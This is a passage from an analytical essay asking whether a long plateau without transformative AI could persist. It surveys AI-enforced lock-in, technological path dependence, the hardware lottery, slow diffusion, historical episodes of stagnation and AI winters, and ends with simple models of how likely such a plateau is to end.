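Caplan thinks a world government would probably begin democratically, perhaps in response to dangers that no country can handle alone, and might later decay into totalitarianism. His example was environmental fears, but a treaty to stop dangerous AI could start the same process if it required inspectors in every country and the power to punish those that refused. Caplan himself wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

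### Lock-in needs tools that a plateau world lacks

In *AGI and Lock-in*, written for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would remove most of the weaknesses that have brought down states. Past governments have lost wars to foreigners, changed course when their leaders died, had to adapt to new technologies, and fallen to rebellions that their own soldiers joined. The three think a government staffed by AI systems could avoid nearly all of this if it also dominated the world.

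The government would first store its aims in a form that resists decay. Computers can keep several copies of a file and go with the majority when they differ. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of damage, the chance that at least two are damaged is only about 0.03%, and more copies make it smaller. For complicated aims, the government could store an AI system that understands them and consult it about new situations.

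AI systems would then do all the work that a government needs people for. They would not grow old or take bribes. Their values might still change as they learned, so the government could regularly restart an original copy and ask it to check the decisions of the others. The government would also keep backups worldwide and watch any group that might build a rival. Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution could last for at least millions of years. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and accepts stagnation, because new discoveries could otherwise disrupt its values.

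Using this to make a ban permanent would require someone to have already built what the ban is supposed to prevent. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A world government run by such systems would be about as large a change as the Industrial Revolution, so the period without transformative AI would have ended before the lock-in began.

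They concede that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability, as might the right combination of other technologies, so a plateau might not rule it out. Existing models can already read huge numbers of messages and flag suspicious ones, which would help a government find secret AI projects. But people would still have to write the rules, run the police and command the army. Those people could change their minds or rebel, and every generation would have to train its successors.

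Other technologies might reduce these problems too. Caplan suggests that if leaders stopped ageing, the question of succession would rarely arise. However, Forethought cites Anders Sandberg's finding that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, evidently because most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

The philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks lock-in would not require a world government, because two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it. Each would have to inspect the other's systems to confirm what they were designed to do. If that were possible, a treaty against further AI development might last as long as the machines enforcing it. This would again stop AI at an advanced level. Current methods for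 examining models are not reliable enough for such inspections.

He also argues that a short period of control could grow into a permanent one. Leaders who are secure for 10 years can use that time to become secure for the next 20, and then for the 40 after that. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in each. They would have about a 70% chance of still being in power after seven periods, or 1,270 years, and about a 42% chance after 17 periods, or 1.3 million years.

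Even so, the leaders would eventually lose power, because with a 5% risk in every period, their chance of still holding it falls toward zero. If the risk halved every period, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about a 90% chance of never losing it. Only a risk that keeps shrinking like this meets Bostrom's condition for a permanent state.

MacAskill assumes that AGI and rapid technological progress will keep giving leaders better means of control. During a plateau, such improvements would mostly have to come from other fields, such as genetics or neuroscience, and each might take much longer than the last. Without them, the leaders would have no reason to expect their second 20 years to be safer than the first. A ban could still become more secure if people grew used to it, but that depends on what later generations believe.

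A small chance of permanent lock-in could still matter over a long wait. Forethought points out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Suppose a plateau has a 0.5% chance each year of ending in transformative AI, and a 0.05% chance of giving way to a regime that permanently bans AI. The regime would come first in one case out of 11. If such regimes instead lasted 1,000 years on average, those worlds would then face the same two chances again, and nearly all of them would eventually reach transformative AI.

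## Could the world get stuck without anyone choosing it?

A ban lasts only while people keep enforcing it, but a society can also get stuck without enforcement, because each person makes a sensible choice given what everyone else has already chosen. If AI research settled on a poor method in this way, or if firms saw no reason to reorganise their work, a plateau could last without any law or dictator to maintain it.

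### How one technology can win by chance

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption makes that technology more valuable to later adopters, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

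Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example in which people choose between two technologies, A and B. When neither has any users, people get a value of 10 from the one they prefer and 8 from the other. Each previous adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first, everyone chooses the one they prefer. But a lead of 20 adoptions adds 2, which cancels that preference. Once A is 21 ahead, even people who prefer B get more value from A, so they choose it and its lead keeps growing.

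Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the score in a coin-tossing game. If the two technologies start level, each has a 50% chance of winning, and it takes 21² = 441 adopters on average for one to get 21 ahead. If A gets 10 ahead, its chance of winning rises to (10 + 21)/42, or about 74%.

An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, analyses the model as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. A lead of 21 is an absorbing state in the strict sense, and all smaller leads are transient. Once A is 21 ahead, the chance that the next adopter picks B is zero, so B can never recover.

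In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) points out that small subsidies soon become useless. When A is 21 adopters ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would win back the people who prefer B. When A is 121 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1, which is more than B was originally worth to them.

### Ways out

Arthur also described a case in which everyone ends up with the worse technology. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. B would be better for everyone once about 30 people had adopted it, but the first adopter picks A, and so does everyone after them.

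Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that anyone who owned B could make money by preventing this. With these payoffs, the owner would have to pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 to make B as attractive as A. If 80 more people then adopted B, they would together get 948 more from it than from an unused A, and the owner could charge them for much of that.

However, the owner has to know the numbers. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish avoidable mistakes, which they think are rare, from choices that turn out badly because nobody knew better at the time. They do not count the second kind as market failures, but such ignorance would be enough for an AI plateau. Investors have no reason to subsidise a neglected method if nobody can tell that it would work, however valuable it would turn out to be.

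Some well-known examples of lock-in are doubtful. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the VHS video format beat Beta because its larger cassette could record for longer. They also cite studies in which the Dvorak keyboard, often described as far superior to QWERTY, is at most 2 to 6% more efficient.

Railway gauge is a stronger example. The British engineer George Stephenson copied the width of his track from horse-drawn coal tramways. Two centuries later, over half of the world's railway routes still use that width, although engineers have usually favoured a wider one. But almost everything else about railways has improved, and trains on this track now travel at 300 kilometres an hour.

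Arthur's result also depends on nobody inventing a third technology. *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016) reviews models that allow new technologies and concludes that lock-in is "a transitory rather than a permanent phenomenon". In one, technologies are coloured balls in an urn, and drawing a special ball adds a new colour. Lock-in can also fail without new inventions if people's tastes differ enough, because some will stay with the minority technology however far behind it falls.

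### Has AI research settled on one method?

AI researchers depend on chips that other people design, so their choice of method could lock in, much as Arthur described. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that ideas often win because they suit available hardware and software, not because they are better. Most of the algorithms behind neural networks existed for decades before researchers widely accepted them. They ran badly on ordinary processors but well on graphics chips, which were originally made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

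She thinks the problem is getting worse as manufacturers tailor their chips to current methods. When she wrote, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern that chips built for Transformers could cause researchers to neglect text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it one piece at a time.

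Some evidence suggests that research has narrowed. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used software to sort AI preprints by topic. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that work involving companies was less varied but more influential than academic work. Their analysis predates ChatGPT. Companies have little reason to keep developing alternatives, since most of the benefit would go to others. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) examined about 41 million natural science papers in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but research using AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower.

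Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, most of the industry's money is going into a dead end, but this year's results show little sign of one. ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI models in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. LeCun could still be right, because a method can improve quickly until it reaches its limit.

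But if language models did reach a limit, researchers could turn to other approaches. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to develop "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. These are also neural networks, so they can run on much the same chips. Researchers can also influence which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

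Past hardware lotteries did not last for centuries. One held back neural networks for three or four decades. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough, and it took about another century for such computers to be built. In both cases, the missing hardware eventually came from other industries. Radio and radar supplied vacuum tubes for computers, and the games industry paid for the graphics chips later used for neural networks. A hardware lottery could hold AI back for much longer only if other industries also stopped producing anything AI could use.

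### People who gain from standing still

A new technology can also stall because it threatens people who benefit from the old one. The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no country has stayed at the forefront of invention for more than a short period. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls this Cardwell's law, and in *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress* (1994) he explains it partly by vested interests. Each wave of progress leaves some people with skills and equipment that would lose value in the next one. They protect themselves through guilds, regulations or political influence, and may eventually become strong enough to stop further progress in their country, even if none of them wants a general plateau.

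Mokyr's reply to his own argument is that resistance in one country doesn't stop its rivals from adopting a technology. He retells a story that in 1579 the city council of Danzig had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned because the loom threatened weavers' jobs. People in the Netherlands were using ribbon looms within about 25 years. Similarly, the contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in 2025 rules out fully automated terminals until 2030, but the Chinese ports of Qingdao and Shanghai already have highly automated ones.

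Rivalry helps more when more countries could restart progress. If a single isolated country had a 10% chance of being open to a disruptive technology in each 25-year generation, it would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of staying closed for 200 years. If there were more countries and their chances were independent, the chance that all of them stayed closed would be 19% with two countries and about 0.02% with ten.

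Advanced AI may be closer to the second case than the third. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and few countries can make advanced chips. The chances are also not independent, because unions, professional bodies and regulators copy one another across borders. But a country that saw a rival gaining from AI would have a strong reason to drop its objections. Fisher and Severini recount that Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and computer scientist, made the same argument about superintelligence in 1993. He thought the advantage would be so large that people would do anything to build it first.

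### Conventions that always tip

In Arthur's model, people never experiment once a technology has won. Two 1993 papers dropped this assumption, H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob. In their models, people do best by doing what others do, such as driving on the same side of the road. They usually choose whatever works best given how others have been behaving, but occasionally they try something else or make a mistake.

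No convention is then permanent, because there is always some chance that enough people will deviate at once to make switching to another convention better for everybody. In the long run, if mistakes are rare, society spends nearly all its time in whichever convention takes the most mistakes to overturn, which is not always the one that would make people best off.

But the wait can be extremely long. Suppose each person in a group has a 10% chance each year of trying a new way of working. If at least 30% of the group try it in the same year, everybody switches. Otherwise, those who tried it go back to the old way the next year. The table shows how the average wait depends on group size.

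| People in the group | How many must try it in the same year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 14 years |
| 20 | 6 | 89 years |
| 50 | 15 | About 13,500 years |
| 100 | 30 | About 41 million years |

The wait for change grows roughly exponentially with the size of the group, because a large group rarely strays far from its average. On these numbers, a whole economy would never change in practice, although in theory the old convention would eventually end.

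Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) shows that the switch happens much faster if people care mainly about what their neighbours do. Suppose the same 100 people stand in a circle and each looks only at the two people on either side. If three in a row try the new way in the same year, they keep each other going, and the people next to them join in a year later. Such a trio appears about once every 12 years, and the new way then reaches everyone within another 50, so the switch takes about 60 years instead of 41 million.

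Adopting AI is probably more like the circle. A firm cares about its own suppliers, customers and competitors, and it can often use AI without waiting for the rest of the economy, so small groups of firms can switch first. The threshold also falls as the new way gets better. If only 10% of the group had to try it, ordinary experimentation would reach that level in about two-thirds of years in a group of 10 and in more than half of years in a group of 100. An exponential wait therefore requires AI to be only slightly better than the old way and useful only if most people change together.

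### Slow adoption

A more familiar reason for delay is that people need time to learn how to use a new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use them each have their own speed limits. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, adoption has to wait for testing. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects over decades, so even in their view slow adoption would not produce a plateau lasting centuries.

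History also suggests that adoption is getting faster. In *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Computers did so faster, and Kishtainy expects AI to be quicker than earlier technologies of this kind, though perhaps less spectacular than enthusiasts hope. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer ones sooner.

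Adoption would have to be very slow to take centuries. Suppose that 10% of work now makes full use of AI, and that the ratio of this work to the rest grows by 10% a year. Half of all work would make full use of AI after 23 years, and 90% after 46. For the halfway point to take 200 years, the ratio could grow by only about 1.1% a year. Firms that adopted AI slowly would have to keep their customers from switching to faster adopters for all that time.

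### Weak links

However, AI could spread everywhere and still not transform the economy. According to Conversable Economist's summary of his 2026 article, Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If one step of a process becomes much faster, the remaining steps still limit the speed of the whole. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. That is about nine years of growth at the usual American rate of 2%.

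One formula that gives the same figure is

output multiplies by (1/(1 − s))^(1/4)

where *s* is the share of tasks that machines do for almost nothing, and the other tasks get the same inputs as before. If *s* is 50%, output rises by 19%. At 90% it rises by 78%, and at 99% it is about 3.2 times as high. A tenfold increase would require machines to do 99.99% of tasks.

The fourth root in the formula means that different tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. If they were easier to substitute and the exponent were 1, automating half of them would double output, and automating 90% would multiply it by 10. The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. If enough of them moved to the remaining half of the tasks to double the inputs there, output would be about 2.4 times as high, even with the fourth root. Spread over 40 years, that increase would shorten the economy's doubling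 time from 25 years to about 14. This is a large change, but still far from the two and a half years that Cotra requires.

Weak links could therefore sustain a diffusion plateau for much longer than slow learning could. AI might do nearly all office work and science while people still did most of the building, nursing and cooking. This would already count as transformative by Karnofsky's long definition, since machines would be doing the tasks that earn over half of wages, but growth might not speed up. Kishtainy points out that much of the economy is physical and likely to remain so, and that AI would have to learn to cut hair and soothe crying toddlers to take over completely.

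Robots could take over much of this work, though, and AI that did nearly all science would help engineers to design them. Physical skill alone is unlikely to be a permanent barrier, because the human body is a physical system that already does the work. But robots would still need land, energy and raw materials, which AI cannot create, and people may always prefer human company for some tasks. Weak links would last for centuries only if such limits held back growth even when machines could do almost everything else.

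## How did earlier periods of technological stagnation end?

Economies have stagnated for much longer than a few centuries before. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technology progressed extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed, and many foraging societies kept their stone-age methods until they met the modern world. Farming changed how people lived, but for thousands of years it did little to make the average person richer. Both periods of stagnation eventually ended in some places, and what ended them is some guide to whether an AI plateau would end too.

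### Why incomes stayed flat

Thomas Malthus described in 1798 how population growth holds income down. The supply of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less food than the last. When people have more than they need to live on, they marry earlier, have more children and lose fewer of them to hunger and disease. More people then share the same land, and income falls until the population stops growing.

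In such an economy, better technology leads to more people, with each of them about as poor as before. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, uses the equation

y = A · p^(−s)

where *y* is income per person, *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and *s* is land's share in production, which he puts at one-third at most. If *s* is one-third and income always returns to the same level, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people.

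*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997) collects evidence for this pattern. By one estimate, European income per person did not grow between 500 and 1500. English wages were about the same in 1800 as in 1300. The potato let Ireland's population grow enormously in the century before the famine of the 1840s but did not raise living standards. After the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, wages rose and the population grew faster.

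People kept inventing things during this time. Kremer objects to calling most of history stagnation when it includes the wheel, the plough, the compass and Euclidean geometry. He sees their effect in the population, which rose from about 170 million in the year 1 to 720 million in 1750. During an AI plateau, researchers could likewise make progress for centuries with little effect on income growth.

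### An equilibrium that ceased to exist

Galor and Weil's model, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000, is the best-known version of unified growth theory, which aims to explain stagnation, the take-off and modern growth with a single set of assumptions. In this model, the economy stays near the Malthusian equilibrium for a very long time and then leaves it without an external shock.

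The model adds three links to Malthus's mechanism. A larger population improves technology faster, because it has more people to think of ideas and more customers for them. Faster progress makes education more worthwhile, since children cannot learn new methods just by watching their parents. Educated people then improve technology even faster.

In Galor and Weil's model, the population is small at first and progress is so slow that parents gain nothing by educating their children. Each improvement in technology supports a few more people, who speed up progress very slightly. Eventually progress is fast enough that schooling becomes worthwhile. Schooling then speeds up progress, which makes schooling more valuable. Galor and Weil call the earlier equilibrium, with slow progress and no schooling, a "pseudo steady state" because it is stable for long periods but disappears in the end.

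Suppose that technology improves by 1% per generation for every 100 million people, and that parents start paying for schooling once it improves by 5% per generation. If land's share of output is one-third, the population grows three times as fast as technology. Starting from 100 million people, it takes about 27 generations, or 670 years, to reach the 500 million at which schooling begins. Income does not rise during this period, and the only warning is that population growth speeds up, with the first doubling taking 17 generations and the last taking seven. The chance that stagnation ends is zero for centuries and then jumps to one, so its early history would be a poor guide to how long it would last.

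Historical growth followed roughly the order in the model. Western Europe's total output grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.6% from 1700 to 1820, but population growth absorbed two-thirds of the increase in both periods. Later, parents had fewer children and educated them more. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

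The escape from stagnation might not be permanent. In Galor and Weil's model, a shrinking population eventually reduces education and slows technological progress, even in a modern economy. They do not predict whether the population will grow or shrink.

### Land masses cut off by the sea

Kremer tested the link between population and technology more directly. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. So if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. Combined with Malthus's mechanism, this implies that the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

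Kremer found that population growth sped up over most of human history. The population grew by less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s growth had reached about 2% a year. It has since slowed, which Kremer attributes to people having fewer children as incomes rise. The early population figures are rough estimates, but there is little doubt that early growth was tiny.

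His second test uses a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If a larger population produces technology faster, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans restored contact after 1492.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
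|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Used to set the model |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.031 |

Among regions isolated by rising seas, the larger ones had more advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

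Kremer notes that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would line up in this order only one time in 24. That is suggestive, but four regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World, for example, also had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also predicts a population for the Americas that is about six times too small.

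The same five regions are a small sample of how plateaus end. Two plateaus ended when people in the Old World and the Americas independently invented farming. Two more ended when Europeans arrived in Australia and Tasmania, where people had still been foraging. The fifth ended when Flinders Island's society died out.

In *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?*, Widdowson suggests that the Earth's size may limit its population and therefore its technology, just as Australia's size seems to have done. But a constant population keeps making progress in Kremer's basic model and, more slowly, in Charles Jones's version. As with constant research effort, only forgetting or a physical ceiling would stop that progress. Kremer mentions that adding forgetting to the model could leave some societies stuck or drive them to extinction, but he thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

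### Growth that faded

Unified growth theory may make the escape from stagnation look too orderly. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone calls periods of rapid premodern growth "efflorescences", and he thinks they were common but temporary. Population, living standards, cities and technology grew together in medieval Europe, in Holland's Golden Age and in China under the Qing dynasty, but none of these episodes led to an industrial society.

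Classical Greece is another example. Living standards improved greatly between about 800 and 300 BC, and houses became larger and better built. Growth then faded over the centuries in which Macedonia and later Rome took control of the Greek cities.

In the medieval Islamic world, scholars developed algebra and made major advances in optics and medicine, but the usual account is that scientific progress slowed from the 12th century. Some historians have blamed the crusades, the Mongol invasions and a shift towards religious learning. Others doubt that the decline came so early. The Mongol ruler whose army sacked Baghdad in 1258 paid for a leading observatory at Maragha, in Iran, the following year, and astronomers in Damascus were still producing new models of the planets in the 14th century.

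Much of the knowledge survived after growth stopped. Scholars in Baghdad translated Greek works into Arabic, and from the 12th century, scholars in Spain translated Arabic works into Latin. Progress resumed in other places, among people who had inherited the books. If the whole world stagnated, there would be no other place where progress could resume, though later generations could still start again from old records.

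### China's high-level trap

The historian Mark Elvin used the term "high-level equilibrium trap" to explain why late imperial China did not mechanise despite its advanced farming, busy markets and considerable scientific knowledge.

Farmers kept finding better ways to combine their seeds, fertiliser, tools and labour. Each improvement produced a surplus, but the population grew until it had consumed the surplus. Eventually farmers were getting as much from the land as premodern methods allowed, and nothing was left over to invest in new methods. Labour was also so cheap that machines weren't worth buying. A machine that costs 100 a year and does the work of two people saves money if a worker costs 60 a year, but not if a worker costs 40.

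Elvin thought China's efficient markets made matters worse. Cotton merchants could buy all the cloth they wanted from peasant households, so the people with capital had little to do with production. The households that spun and wove the cotton had no capital.

An essay titled *The High-level Equilibrium Trap* finds several traps in this account and doubts some of them. Elvin's basic diagram assumes that farming technology is fixed, so it cannot explain why nobody invented anything better. There was also money to invest. By one estimate, about 30% of rural output was potentially available as a surplus, and landlords, moneylenders and the state took much of it. It is harder to explain why they did not spend it on better methods.

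The trap can occur even without a poor population, when an old technology is so well developed that it beats a new one that would eventually overtake it. In the early 20th century, Chinese boats still carried most goods more cheaply than railways on comparable routes. Canals also carried Manchester's cotton more cheaply than the railway for half a century after the line opened in the 1830s. Railways improved anyway, because they were already worth building elsewhere. A new technology that wasn't yet worth building anywhere could take much longer to improve.

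The essay concludes that if a country did reach Elvin's equilibrium, only an outside shock could release it. China's shock came largely from abroad. Britain forced it to open more ports in the 1840s, and steamships, railways and modern factories followed. But rapid, sustained growth began only after the government started its own reforms in 1978, so contact with better technology was not enough.

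### Was Britain lucky?

If Britain escaped stagnation by luck, other worlds much like this one might never have industrialised. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, largely agrees with the historian Peer Vries that the escape had many causes. Both reject unified growth theory. The size of the world's population cannot explain why growth took off in Britain rather than China. The number of educated or urban people in one country cannot explain it either, because other civilisations had more of them earlier.

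Goldstone argues that several conditions had to come together, and that only 18th-century Britain had all of them. Inventors needed rules that let them profit from their work. Engineers had to be able to measure and improve the efficiency of machines, and craftsmen had to be able to build them. Steam engines also depended on an understanding of vacuums and air pressure that had spread beyond a small elite.

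Even the demand for cotton machines had unusual origins. British merchants used Indian cloth to buy slaves in Africa, and African buyers rejected British substitutes, so British manufacturers had a strong reason to match Indian quality at a competitive price. Pomeranz, a historian of China, emphasises other advantages. He argues that markets worked as well in China as in Western Europe, and that the most developed areas of both ran short of resources. In his account, Britain escaped through new technology combined with coal, resources from the Americas and favourable world events.

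Goldstone also warns against reasoning backwards from a known outcome. Some historians credit Europe's success to competition between its states. But if China had industrialised first, one could easily argue that Europe's constant wars had ruined its chances, while China benefited from peace, low taxes and a huge market.

Even if luck determined where and when industrialisation began, it could still have been likely in the long run. If ten regions each had a 1% chance per century of bringing the right conditions together, at least one would succeed in about 10% of centuries, and the average wait would be about 1,000 years. But Goldstone thinks the British combination of conditions was unlikely to have arisen anywhere else in world history. Bostrom also accepts that a re-run of history might have had only slow invention and no Industrial Revolution, though he would still expect slow invention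 to produce most important capabilities eventually.

The Industrial Revolution cannot settle whether accumulated knowledge eventually ends stagnation, because British methods spread abroad within decades and no other country had time to industrialize independently. Farming is a better test because people invented it separately in several parts of the world. However, they all did so after the ice age, within several thousand years of one another, so a warmer and steadier climate may have mattered as much as accumulated knowledge.

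The cases differ in whether the end came from inside or outside.

| Stagnation | Approximate length | What ended it | Inside or outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging in the Old World | Nearly 200,000 years | Farming, as the climate warmed | Inside |
| Foraging in Australia and Tasmania | Tens of thousands of years | European colonisation | Outside |
| Flat incomes in farming Britain | More than 5,000 years | Industrialisation | Inside, with foreign ideas and materials |
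| Flat incomes in late imperial China | About 500 years | Foreign technology, and later domestic reform | Mostly outside |
| Slower growth in Greece and the Middle East | Many centuries | Industrial methods from western Europe | Mostly outside |

Most of these societies had to wait for someone else to make the breakthrough. Even Britain got farming, metalworking and much of its mathematics from abroad, so its success depended partly on a much larger connected world. This is somewhat encouraging, because a world on an AI plateau would have billions of connected people.

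### Two AI winters

AI research has had two slumps, called AI winters, which were much shorter and smaller than the other cases.

Historians usually date the first AI winter from about 1974 to 1980. Early researchers had made bold promises, but their programs worked only on small problems, because larger ones had far too many possibilities to search. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a report for a British research council, and Britain cut most of its AI funding. The American military research agency DARPA also became less willing to pay for open-ended work.

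Funding for AI returned with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan began a large national programme to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain started their own partly in response.

The second AI winter began around 1987. Many expert systems ran on specialised computers, and that market collapsed when ordinary workstations became cheaper and faster. Expert systems were also expensive to update and failed on unusual cases. Japan's Fifth Generation computing programme ended in 1992 without achieving its main aims. Funding recovered gradually during the 1990s, helped by faster computers and by methods that learned from data. Neural networks became dominant only after 2012, but even if the winter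 is counted as lasting until then, it lasted about 25 years.

Research continued throughout both AI winters. In the late 1980s and 1990s, Yann LeCun and his colleagues built neural networks that read handwritten digits, and banks later used them to read cheques. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997.

A future slump would probably leave more research going than these earlier ones did. DARPA's main AI programme of the 1980s cost about $1 billion over a decade. Four technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, and a 90% cut would still leave more than $70 billion a year. These sums cover different things, and inflation narrows the gap, but it remains very large.

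AI may also be an unusually favourable example. People call its periods of stagnation winters because progress later resumed. Passenger airships, by contrast, largely disappeared after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937 and have not returned on any scale in nearly 90 years. Studying only technologies that recovered would make recovery seem inevitable.

### How far the past is a guide

In a worldwide plateau, no colonists would arrive with better methods, and no foreign rival would frighten a government into reform. So the main precedents are the few plateaus that ended from within.

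Observation selection is also a problem, and it weakens Chalmers's argument from evolution too. Modern historians can study the Industrial Revolution only because it happened. Suppose one theory holds that 90% of farming civilisations industrialise within 10,000 years, and another that only 10% do. A visitor who picked a civilisation at random and found that it had industrialised within that time should raise the odds of the first theory against the second ninefold. But historians in an industrial civilisation would find an industrial revolution in their own past whichever theory was true, so it is much less clear that their finding supports the first theory.

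Philosophers disagree about this. Some think people should favour theories that predict more observers in their situation. The first theory predicts nine times as many industrial civilisations, so on this view the historians should favour it as strongly as the visitor does.

The isolated land masses partly avoid the problem, because Europeans observed Australia and Tasmania from outside while the people there still lived by foraging. Those cases show that technology can plateau for 10,000 years in a small population, but not how likely such a plateau would be in a population of billions.

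The sample is also tiny. If the only evidence were a single wait of 10,000 years between the first farms and the first factories, and the yearly chance of industrialising had been constant, the 95% interval for the average wait would run from about 2,700 to about 395,000 years. Kremer's reasoning implies that the chance was rising as the population grew, which would make the past wait a poor guide to the next one.

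The feedback that ended the Malthusian plateau has also weakened, because better technology no longer leads to larger populations in rich countries. For the feedback to continue, higher incomes would have to pay for more scientists, or AI systems would have to do more of the research.

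## How long could the wait last, and what else might end it?

History gives only a rough idea of how likely a plateau is to end in any one year, and that chance may change over time. It could rise as knowledge accumulates, or fall as funding shrinks and the easier ideas run out. Whether a plateau can be permanent depends almost entirely on how the chance changes, rather than on its initial size.

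### Three plateaus that start alike

Suppose three kinds of plateau each have a 1% chance of ending in their first year. In a *steady* plateau, the annual chance stays at 1%. In a *slowing* plateau, the annual chance after *t* years is 1/(100 + t), which falls to 0.5% by year 100 and 0.25% by year 300. In a *fading* plateau, it is 100/(100 + t)², which falls to 0.25% by year 100 and about 0.06% by year 300.

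If the hazard rate h is constant, the share of plateaus still going after t years is exp(−ht). If the rate changes, the sum of the yearly chances of ending so far replaces ht. That sum is t/100 for a steady plateau, ln((100 + t)/100) for a slowing one and t/(100 + t) for a fading one.

| Kind of plateau | Still going after 50 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 61% | 5% | 0.005% | 0% |
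| Slowing | 67% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| Fading | 72% | 47% | 40% | 37% |

After 50 years the shares are so close that people living through a plateau could hardly tell which kind of plateau they were in, but by year 1,000 the differences are enormous.

Every slowing plateau ends eventually, but the average wait is infinite. Half of these plateaus end within 100 years, so the median wait is only 100 years. Half of the rest end in the next 200 years, half of what remains in the 400 years after that, and the pattern continues without end. Each group is half as big as the one before it but lasts about twice as long, so each adds roughly the same amount to the average.

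For a fading plateau, the yearly chances of escape never add up to more than 1, so the share of these plateaus still going never drops below 1/e, or 37%. This meets Bostrom's condition for permanence, even though the chance of escape never reaches zero.

### What people learn by waiting

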